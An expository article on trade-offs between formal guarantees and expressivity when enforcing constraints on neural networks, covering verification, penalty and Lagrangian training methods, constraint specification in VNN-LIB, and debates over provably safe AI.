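# Trade-offs between formal guarantees and expressivity when enforcing constraints on neural networks

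## What it means to enforce a constraint on a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives useful outputs. Engineers use neural networks to model and control physical systems, where some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input, such as a command outside a machine's operating limits or a prediction that breaks a physical law. Enforcing a constraint on a network means preventing such outputs. Engineers can prove that a trained network never produces them, train the network to produce them only rarely, or build the network so that it cannot produce them.

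Researchers often describe the choice as a trade-off between guarantees and expressivity, the range of functions that a class of networks can represent or approximate. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) illustrates the concern with an extreme case. Suppose the output must be at most 1. A network that returns 0 for every input satisfies this constraint but is useless. Whether less drastic methods also limit expressivity depends on the constraint.

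### Networks, training and constraints

A neural network is a function f_θ, where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input x and its output are both lists of numbers. A standard feedforward network passes x through a chain of layers. Each layer computes Az + b from its input z, where the matrix A holds the layer's weights and the vector b holds its biases. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each coordinate of the result. Each such coordinate is called a neuron. Without activations, the whole chain would reduce to a single map of the form Az + b, as Zhao shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max{t, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of linear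 pieces.

To set θ from examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the engineer picks a score for the error on one example, such as the squared difference between f_θ(xᵢ) and yᵢ, and averages it over the examples to get an objective J(θ). Gradient descent then repeatedly applies the small update θ ← θ − η∇J(θ), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇J points in the direction in which J rises fastest. This procedure uses no inputs outside the examples. However accurate the result, training offers no formal guarantee about the network's behaviour, as Manino, Farias and colleagues stress in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

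A constraint on a network f requires f(x) to lie in C(x) for every x in X, where X is a named set of inputs and C(x) is the set of permitted outputs, which may change with the input. The network may never violate a hard constraint on X, as opposed to a constraint that training only encourages. The most familiar case is robustness to small disturbances. For an image c and a radius ε, X contains every image within distance ε of c, and the permitted outputs are those that give the top score to the class the network assigns to c. In control, the permitted set often varies with the input because the safe commands depend on where the vehicle is.

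A network with two hidden neurons makes the definitions concrete:

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1], with the constraint N(x) ≤ 1.

Inside the interval, only ReLU(x) has a hinge, at x = 0, so there are two cases. For −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 and ReLU(x) = 0, so N(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, N(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The range is exactly [0, 1], so the constraint holds, with N(x) equal to the upper limit throughout the right half of the interval.

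### Why good test results do not settle the matter

Those two cases dispose of infinitely many inputs at once, which no list of test runs can do. To see how much a list can miss, add three more neurons to N:

S(x) = 10,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5001) + ReLU(x − 0.5002)].

S is 0 everywhere except for a spike between 0.5 and 0.5002, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The network N + S therefore reaches 2 at x = 0.5001 and violates the constraint throughout the spike, but it still passes a test at all 2,001 multiples of 0.001 from −1 to 1.

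Random tests do somewhat better. The spike takes up one ten-thousandth of the interval, so 10,000 uniformly random inputs all miss it with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and it takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for software in general, where a failure on one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of executions to show up. Average error is no better as a warning, since the mean squared difference between N + S and N is about 0.00003 even though the largest difference is 1. Zhao notes more generally that a function can be close to its target on average and still behave badly in regions of negligible probability.

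The spike is contrived, but trained networks have similar failures. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly in a way that alters the network's output. Finding them deliberately takes little computation, but random noise rarely produces them unless it is large.

Enough random tests can support a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below some threshold at a stated level of confidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes this kind of certification for regulators, states that there is always some probability that the true rate is higher. Even a correct bound on the failure rate allows violations, which a hard constraint does not.

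Testing amounts to proof when X is finite and small enough to check every element. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides the input space into discrete values, evaluates the network on every one and records the deviations in a lookup table, so the resulting performance figure is exact. The method depends on having few input variables. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a single 32-bit number, but three such numbers have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, which is too many to test.

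### Certification, underenforcement and restriction

Certification means looking for a certificate, a checkable computation or proof that the constraint holds on X, without changing the trained network. The case analysis of N is a certificate. For larger networks, a program called a verifier checks the constraint and returns true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never returns true when the constraint is violated. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the constraint holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that the verifier return true whenever the constraint holds. Under that definition, a program that searches for violations and returns true when it finds none is complete, even though it is unsound.

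Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Achieving both soundness and completeness is harder. For common ReLU networks, the complete decision problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known method for solving it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A sound but incomplete verifier can save time, but it may not give an answer.

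A soundness guarantee also applies only to the mathematical model of the network that the verifier analyses. Most verifiers analyse a network over the real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In an example from Manino and colleagues, the activation x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller number at an x just above 15.

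Underenforcement reduces violations without ruling them out. The most common method adds a penalty to the training objective whenever an example violates the constraint. Underenforcement works with almost any constraint and does not change the network's architecture. *SOC-Net* (2026) states the usual objection, that penalties reduce violations on inputs like the training data but do not guarantee that every output is permitted.

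Restriction narrows the class of networks so that every choice of θ satisfies the constraint. For example, the engineer can limit the weights or append a final layer that moves forbidden outputs into the permitted set. The guarantee holds before training begins, and training cannot undo it. *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (2025) notes a practical drawback: specially designed models tend to handle only particular kinds of constraint. Most people worry more about the loss of expressivity, of which the constant network is the extreme case.

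### Does universal approximation survive a constraint?

The standard measure of expressivity is universal approximation. A class of networks has this property on a closed and bounded set K if, for every continuous function g on K and every ε > 0, some network in the class stays within ε of g at every point of K. By the universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer have the property whenever their activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, as is true of ReLU.

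A one-dimensional construction shows why such a result is plausible. Let g be a function on [0, 1] that changes by at most ρ per unit of input. We cut the interval into pieces of length ε/ρ and give each cut a hidden unit that switches from 0 to 1 there, weighted by the change in g since the last cut. The sum is a staircase that stays within ε of g and needs about ρ/ε units. Steep ReLU ramps can replace the steps. The same idea on a grid in d dimensions needs about (ρ/ε)^d cells. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 cells for one input and 10²⁰ for ten. The theorem gives neither the size of the network nor a way to find its parameters.

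A network can approximate a target closely and still violate a constraint that the target satisfies. The target g(x) = 1 satisfies "at most 1", but a network that always returns 1 + ε is within ε of the target and violates the constraint at every input. Min and Azizan observe that such violations are most likely where the target only just meets the constraint, as N does for every x between 0 and 1.

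Expressivity under a constraint is best judged by whether networks that satisfy the constraint can approximate every target that satisfies it as closely as desired. They can when the constraint is that the output is at most 1. Replacing the output f(x) with min{f(x), 1}, which a ReLU computes as 1 − ReLU(1 − f(x)), guarantees the constraint for every input. If the target never exceeds 1 and f is within ε of it, the capped network is also within ε, because capping f at 1 cannot move it farther from the target.

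The same conclusion holds for much wider families of constraints. *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers* (2021) proved a version for any closed and bounded permitted set, but only for a network with randomised outputs. Every output lies in the set, and their average approximates the target. Min and Azizan proved it for ordinary networks under linear inequalities whose coefficients vary with the input, if the inequalities are linearly independent at each input. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, removed the independence requirement, which had also limited the number of inequalities.

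Enforcing monotonicity can exclude some monotone functions, depending on the method. Suppose an engineer ensures that the output never falls as the input rises by forbidding negative weights. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a ReLU network under this restriction can compute only convex functions, whose graphs bend upwards. N never falls, but it bends downwards at 0, so no such network can compute it. If a convex function h is within e of N everywhere, then h(0) is at least 1 − e. Convexity also requires h(0) ≤ (h(−1) + h(1))/2, which is at most (e + 1 + e)/2, so e ≥ 1/4. The straight line x/2 + 3/4 achieves an error of 1/4, and adding neurons cannot reduce it further. Yet with a threshold activation, which jumps from 0 to 1, non-negative weights and four layers are enough to approximate every monotone function. The loss of expressivity therefore comes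 from combining non-negative weights with ReLU, not from monotonicity itself.

### Three losses that look alike

Reduced expressivity is one possible reason that a network with a guarantee performs worse than an unconstrained one. It causes the gap of 1/4, which more data or longer training would not reduce because the constrained class contains no good approximation to N.

In other cases the class contains a good function and training does not find it. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate the causes with an inequality. On average, the error of a trained network exceeds the best possible error by at most

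approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

Approximation error measures what the class cannot represent. Statistical error comes from having finitely many examples. Optimisation error is the gap between the training algorithm's result and the best fit to those examples.

Even perfect optimisation may fail, because the examples may contain too little information. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, study functions that small networks approximate very well, with an error that shrinks arbitrarily fast as the number of weights grows. They prove that no method can recover all such functions from samples at a matching rate. With many inputs and mean-square error, the error that a method can guarantee shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes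 nearly four times the data.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, are as expressive as ordinary networks for classification. Every ordinary network g magnifies changes by at most some factor L, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz, and it picks the same class as g because dividing all the scores by L leaves the highest one highest. 1-Lipschitz networks had a reputation for poor accuracy, which many people put down to limited expressivity. The paper traced part of the poor accuracy to a scaling factor in the training objective that most software sets to 1 by default. With the factor adjusted, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The constraint does limit expressivity when the numerical output itself matters.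 For example, every 1-Lipschitz function differs from 2x by at least 1 somewhere on [−1, 1].

Finally, a network can satisfy its constraint while the available verifier fails to prove it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a small network that correctly classifies every input in three intervals. Interval bound propagation, the least computationally expensive way to get guaranteed output bounds, returns the range [−1, 1] for all three intervals, so it cannot establish even the sign of the output. It also gives an upper bound of 2 for N, whose true maximum is 1. The looseness of these bounds depends as much on how the network is written as on the verifier. The network 1 − ReLU(−x) computes the same function as N on [−1, 1], and interval bound propagation returns exactly [0, 1] for it.

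## Writing a constraint that can be checked

Engineers must write a constraint as a formula before they can enforce it or prove that a network satisfies it. The formula must specify which inputs it covers, which outputs it permits, whether it refers to real numbers or to a computer's rounded arithmetic, and how large a numerical discrepancy it allows.

The choice of tolerance can change whether a checker reports that a constraint holds. The network N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals exactly 1 for every x from 0 to 1, so it satisfies N(x) ≤ 1. If a checker allows for rounding by treating any output above 0.9999 as a violation, all those inputs become counterexamples to a constraint that holds. The annual competition for neural network verifiers used to allow a tolerance of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition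 (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two tools could then give contradictory answers and both count as correct. The organisers now require the inputs of a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and a violation that depends on the output tolerance of 0.0001 can no longer refute another tool's proof.

In deployment, the tolerance should make the constraint stricter, so that the network stays slightly inside its limit. If rounding shifts the output by at most δ, a proof over the real numbers that the output never exceeds 1 − δ guarantees that the computed output never exceeds 1. No such proof exists for N, because its output reaches 1.

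The input set needs a formula too. For a network that reads a speed and a distance, the ranges of the two sensors define the set. Nobody has a formula for the set of all photographs of pedestrians, so engineers choose particular photographs and state the constraint over a small neighbourhood of each. A constraint on the neighbourhood of one chosen input is called local, while a global constraint covers every input the network may receive.

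### Six kinds of constraint

| Kind | Formula | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | Global |
| Input-dependent affine inequalities | A(x)f(x) ≤ b(x) | Global |
| Equalities | A(x)f(x) = b(x) | Global |
| Local robustness | f_k(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ k, whenever ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε | Local |
| Monotonicity | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ | Global, over pairs of inputs |
| Safety over time | x_t stays in a safe set for every t, where x_{t+1} = g(x_t, f(x_t)) | Global, over all starting states |

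Output bounds are the simplest kind, with fixed limits l and u. An affine inequality multiplies the outputs by coefficients A(x), adds the results, and compares the sum with a limit b(x). The coefficients and limits can depend on the input x in any way. For example, suppose a network sets a car's braking deceleration from its speed v and its distance d to an obstacle. At constant deceleration, the car stops in time if the deceleration is at least v²/(2d). This formula is nonlinear in v and d, but the constraint is still affine because, for any given input, it is just a lower limit on the output. At 20 metres per second, the limit is 4 m/s² when the obstacle is 50 metres away and 8 m/s² when it is 25 metres away.

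Constraints can also contradict each other. If the brakes cannot exceed 8 m/s², then at 20 m/s with less than 25 metres left to stop, no output satisfies both the braking limit and the requirement to stop in time. The method of Min and Azizan assumes that every input has at least one permitted output. Whoever writes the constraint has to ensure this, usually by removing situations with no permitted output from the input set and proving separately that the car never enters them.

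Equalities typically express conservation laws. If a pipe carrying x litres per second splits in two, the predicted flows must satisfy f₁(x) + f₂(x) = x. Min and Azizan treat an equality as a pair of inequalities with the same lower and upper limits. In practice, an ordinary trained network may well satisfy an inequality with room to spare, but it will almost never satisfy an equality exactly. Rounding adds to the difficulty, since 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. An engineer therefore has to build the equality into the network or accept a stated tolerance.

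With ten classes, local robustness takes nine inequalities, which together require the assigned class k to score higher than every other class on inputs near c. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, those that differ from c by at most 0.1 in every pixel fill at most 0.2^784, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure exaggerates how little a certificate covers. Still, certificates for 10,000 test images cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, and a new image will usually lie outside all of them.

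Requiring the same robustness everywhere cannot remove this limitation. If any two images within ε of each other had to receive the same class, the classifier would have to give every image the same class, because a chain of steps no longer than ε connects any two images and the class could not change at any step. This loss of expressivity comes from the constraint itself, so it occurs whatever method enforces it. Workable global constraints instead limit how much the classifier's scores f can change between inputs, for example by requiring |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for a fixed L.

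Monotonicity also compares two inputs. A lender might require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers an applicant's score. No single output can violate this requirement. The spiked network N + S violates it because the output falls from 2 at x = 0.5001 to 1 at x = 0.5002. To fit the usual form, an engineer runs two copies of the network side by side, takes pairs (x, x′) with x ≤ x′ as the input set, and permits the output pairs (a, b) with a ≤ b. This doubles the number of input variables.

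Safety over time concerns a loop. The network reads the state of a machine, issues a command, and thereby changes the state that it reads next. The function g in the table describes that change. Consider a tank that holds h litres and must always hold between 2 and 8. Each minute the network adds f(h) litres and 1 litre drains away, so the next level is h + f(h) − 1. A safe level stays safe for one step if

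3 − h ≤ f(h) ≤ 9 − h, for every h from 2 to 8.

If the tank starts in the safe range and every step keeps it there, it stays there forever, so a requirement over unlimited time reduces to an affine inequality on a single step. This works only for a set of states that the controller can always stay inside. The set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet is often too large, because it can include states from which failure is unavoidable, such as that of a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall.

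Engineers show that a system settles at a target state by using a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. If the network predicts the state's velocity f(x), the constraint is ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x) for some positive α, which is again affine in the output. Min and Azizan built their method on earlier work in control that enforced a single inequality of this kind.

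### VNN-LIB, the standard language

Engineers pass constraints to verifiers in a language called VNN-LIB. Each query is a text file, and the network is stored separately in a common format called ONNX. The query lists the conditions that a counterexample to the constraint would meet. For N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1], these are x ≥ −1, x ≤ 1 and y > 1, where y = N(x). If no input meets all of them, the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and the constraint holds.

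This inversion makes some mistakes easy. If the output condition is written as y ≥ 1 instead of y > 1, N fails because its output reaches 1. If the input conditions contradict each other, as x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 do, no input meets them, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and every network passes. Running the query once without its output condition exposes this second mistake, because the verifier should then find an input.

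*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fix deeper problems with version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It had no way to specify whether a query concerned real or floating-point numbers. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so monotonicity could not be stated directly. Engineers worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one larger network before verification, but then the file they verified was not the file they deployed, and the verifier could not reuse results from one copy for the other.

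In version 2.0, a monotonicity query for a network on [−1, 1] looks like this, after a line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= U[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same network. For N + S, the inputs 0.5001 and 0.5002 satisfy the query and so disprove monotonicity. A related declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, so an engineer can compare a network before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also supports several inputs and outputs, as well as conditions on values inside the network.

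Anyone writing a query must now declare a number type. With `float32`, the query is about 32-bit arithmetic. With `real`, as above, the writer explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts the risk. Roy and colleagues included this option so that the language would still work with existing verifiers.

A query contains a fixed list of networks and conditions, so it can describe three steps of the tank with three linked copies of the controller, but it cannot directly express "at every future time". The engineer has to find the one-step condition first. A query's meaning also depends on what the network file computes, and ONNX still has no formal definition of that. Roy and colleagues specify precisely what such a definition must provide, but someone has to write one for each ONNX version.

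### A stable prediction can be wrong

A constraint can be well formed and correctly proved yet fail to capture what engineers want. Local robustness is the standard example. Engineers want a classifier that recognises pedestrians despite a little noise, but the constraint requires only that the noise leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Brau and colleagues point out that if the classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the certificate guarantees the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood of that image. A classifier that assigns every image to the same class is perfectly robust, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time.

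The neighbourhood can also be too large. Suppose the correct class changes at x = 0.5, and an engineer requires robustness within 0.1 of x = 0.45. A network that meets this requirement gives the same class to all inputs from 0.35 to 0.55, so a certificate of its robustness also proves that it misclassifies inputs on one side of 0.5.

Researchers partly address this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with provable stability. They judge correctness using labels that people attached to the test set. A deployed network receives inputs without labels, so it can certify stability but not correctness. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the input arrives, and Brau and colleagues see no current approach that comes close to this.

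### Can anyone specify safety?

Some researchers want to extend proofs from narrow properties to the safety of whole AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the tank example, the drainage equation is the world model, the range from 2 to 8 litres is the specification, and the one-step argument is the certificate. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and argues that proof is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence.

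A proof covers every situation in the model, including those that no tester thought of. Nobody needs to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a small, well-understood program can check it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols and apply to the physical world only through a model of it. He argues that nobody can build a detailed enough model for the threats that worry people most. For example, if the tank springs a leak that the model omits, it can run dry even though the proof is still valid.

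Engineers can account for the leak by making the model more cautious. If drainage can vary from 0.5 to 1.5 litres a minute, the permitted commands run from 3.5 − h to 8.5 − h, a range of 5 litres instead of 6. In general, the range is 6 litres minus the spread in the drainage. Once the spread exceeds 6 litres, no command is safe in the model, so no controller can be certified. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still leave the system something useful to do. This is often possible for a tank or an aircraft, because engineers know the physics and can measure the uncertainty, but nobody has a comparable model for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

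Defining harm is a separate problem, because even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes to forbid. A water level can be expressed as a number, but there is no agreed formula for manipulation or unfairness.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. The original plan was to run AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools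 for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now puts £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, gives two reasons for the change: AI advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. Neither reason implies that safety is impossible to specify, though the change does move the programme to systems where specification is easier. ARIA argues that attacks on "pure cyber" systems can only arrive as bits sent through wires, which limits the ways in. Formal methods also have a track record there. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which formally verified software withstood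 sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA still hopes to extend it to energy grids and medical devices. So far, the programme's work offers little evidence for or against the broader claim about AI systems as a whole.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a serious objection to all such plans, but that objection has weakened quickly. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, written with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic also reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's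 Last Theorem. For software, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the translated code correct.

Checking is also fast. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is the one people meant to prove. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats that check as a separate task. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before the proof appeared. The community then put the statement in its own file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's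 theorem matched it. People had to do little of this work. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of its 175,187 files contain the entire claim, although a reader must also trust the definitions that those files import.

The Riemann hypothesis is about as easy to specify correctly as a statement gets, because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Less settled statements are easier to formalize incorrectly. In a January 2026 thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Tomas Skrivan concluded that a published formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, was probably wrong. A valid proof of a wrong statement would leave the original question open.

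Neural networks also differ in how easily their constraints can be stated. Output bounds, conservation laws and the tank's one-step condition each take a line or two, and an engineer can check them against the machine's documentation. Easier proofs would directly help with these constraints, but not with the pedestrian detector, because there is no statement to prove about it. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the ARIA programme funds work on how people write and audit them. The thesis also treats acceptable risk as a decision for the people it affects, and better proof tools cannot replace that decision.

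One way AI can help find bad specifications is by quickly searching for useless systems that satisfy them. For example, a natural requirement for compression software is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that copies its input meets this requirement without saving any space. Whoever wrote the specification then has to decide which condition is missing.

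## Penalising violations and bounding those that remain

If a constraint can be written as a formula, an engineer can measure how badly an output violates it and train the network to reduce the violation. This penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, and it applies only to the training inputs. Random sampling can then bound how often the trained network violates the constraint, provided the samples resemble the inputs it will receive in use.

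### Adding a penalty

A problem with a single parameter shows what a penalty does. Suppose an engineer wants to minimise (w − 2)² subject to w ≤ 1. The best permitted value is w = 1, because the objective keeps falling until w reaches 2. The quadratic penalty method drops the constraint and minimises

(w − 2)² + λ max(0, w − 1)²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For w above 1, the derivative is 2(w − 2) + 2λ(w − 1), which equals zero at w = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ). That gives 1.5 for λ = 1, about 1.09 for λ = 10 and about 1.01 for λ = 100. The remaining violation is exactly 1/(1 + λ), so no finite weight removes it.

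Large weights also make training harder. The second derivative here is 2(1 + λ), so gradient descent diverges unless its step size is below 1/(1 + λ). In a network, such small steps slow learning for every parameter, including those that barely affect the constraint. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the classical remedy is to solve a sequence of problems with increasingly heavy penalties, but engineers rarely train networks this way.

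A linear penalty, λ max(0, w − 1), can enforce w ≤ 1 exactly. Its slope is λ however small the violation, while the objective falls at a rate of 2 as w rises past 1. If λ is below 2, the minimum is at w = 2 − λ/2, which still violates the constraint, but if λ is 2 or more, the minimum is at exactly w = 1. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, state the general rule that a linear penalty can be exact at a large enough finite weight, while a quadratic one is generally exact only as its weight tends to infinity.

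Even an exact penalty gives no information about unseen inputs. In the example, the constraint applies to w itself, so checking one number is enough, but training a network computes the penalty at only some of the inputs that the constraint covers. The spiked network N + S stays within its limit at every multiple of 0.001, so a penalty measured at those points is zero, as is its gradient, and training would leave the spike in place whatever the value of λ.

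### Adjusting the weight during training

Many training objectives penalise the whole constrained quantity, not just the part above the limit. In the example this gives (w − 2)² + λw, which is minimised at w = 2 − λ/2. Only λ = 2 gives the right answer, w = 1. With λ = 1 the result is 1.5, a violation, and with λ = 3 it is 0.5, needlessly far below the limit. The correct weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best objective value would improve if the limit were loosened.

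The Lagrangian method searches for this weight while it trains. It starts from λ = 0 and alternates between reducing (w − 2)² + λ(w − 1) and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(w − 1)}.

The multiplier λ grows while w violates the constraint and shrinks when w strictly satisfies it. If η = 1 and each round minimises over w exactly, λ takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 while w takes the values 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, so each round halves the violation. In network training, a single gradient step replaces the exact minimisation.

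The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty with weight σ/2 and updates the multiplier with step size σ. *Inequality-Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026) gives a version of this for neural networks. With σ = 18, and so a penalty weight of 9, the example yields w = 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001 in three successive rounds. The quadratic penalty alone would need a weight of 999 to reach 1.001.

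### Do constrained methods work better than penalties?

*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) describes an early test on a real network, trained to locate 17 joints of a walking person from a photograph. Six constraints required the predicted body to be symmetrical, for example with forearms of equal length. In the hard-constraint version, each training step solved a large system of linear equations to find an update that satisfied a linear approximation of the constraints. The results were no better than with a quadratic penalty, and each step took 10 to 100 times as long. The network did not satisfy the constraints exactly even on its training images.

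Márquez-Neila and colleagues blame the need to work in batches. Each step could handle the constraints for at most 128 images, so the next step could undo its work. Similar constraints also have nearly parallel linear approximations, which intersect far away, so solving them exactly could move the parameters a long way in a bad direction. The same erratic behaviour appeared in an artificial problem with a million variables and 200 slightly incompatible constraints. This is evidence against one training algorithm but little evidence about guarantees in general, because "hard" here meant exact on the training images, and the study did not build symmetry into the network.

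Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for the Lagrangian method, which takes much less computation, over fixed weights on the constrained quantity. One of their reasons is that sometimes no fixed weight works. For example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, has the solution x = π/6. With a fixed weight c, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x, which is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an end. Weights below 1 give x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and weights above 1 give x = 0, which is far stricter than necessary.

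Their other main practical reason is that tuning takes a lot of computation. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. None came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the same 20 numbers did when used as step sizes for the multiplier. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the closest fixed weight, and added about 5% to the training time. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but every trial requires a full training run.

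Their argument has two limits. First, it does not apply to penalties that act only when a constraint is violated, such as the two in the previous example. Second, the plain Lagrangian method does not converge on the cosine problem unless something damps the multiplier's updates. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that a popular way of damping them amounts to the augmented Lagrangian method.

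In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify handwritten digits while also reconstructing each image with a squared error of at most 0.01. They compared a quadratic penalty on violations, whose weight rose during training, with a fixed weight on the error itself. The strictest rising schedules satisfied the constraint on 84% of training images but only about 75% of test images, while a fixed weight of 1,000 satisfied it on 85% and 82.5%. A likely explanation is that a penalty on violations stops acting at the limit, so many images end up barely inside it, while a fixed weight keeps reducing the error and leaves a margin. The margin came with lower classification accuracy. The fixed weight classified 95.5% of test digits correctly, compared with 96.2% for a gentler rising schedule that also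 satisfied 75% of the test constraints.

Wiedemann and colleagues measured violations more finely. They fitted an increasing function of one variable to 100 noisy measurements of a curve whose middle section slopes slightly downwards, so the constraint conflicts with the data. They enforced a non-negative slope at 200 points during training, then checked the slope at 10,000 points. They repeated each method 100 times.

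| Method | Points in violation | Runs with no violation found | Mean error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24% | 0 of 100 | 0.078 |
| Linear penalty | 0.6% | 2 of 100 | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian | 2.0% | 2 of 100 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.5% | 73 of 100 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotone architecture | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty outperformed the plain Lagrangian method on every measure of violation. The remaining violations were also small, with the steepest downward slope averaging 0.0003, compared with 1.2 without any constraint. Violations of this size would be acceptable in many applications, but not all. In finance, for instance, even a slightly inconsistent price surface can allow risk-free profit and disrupt the models that use it.

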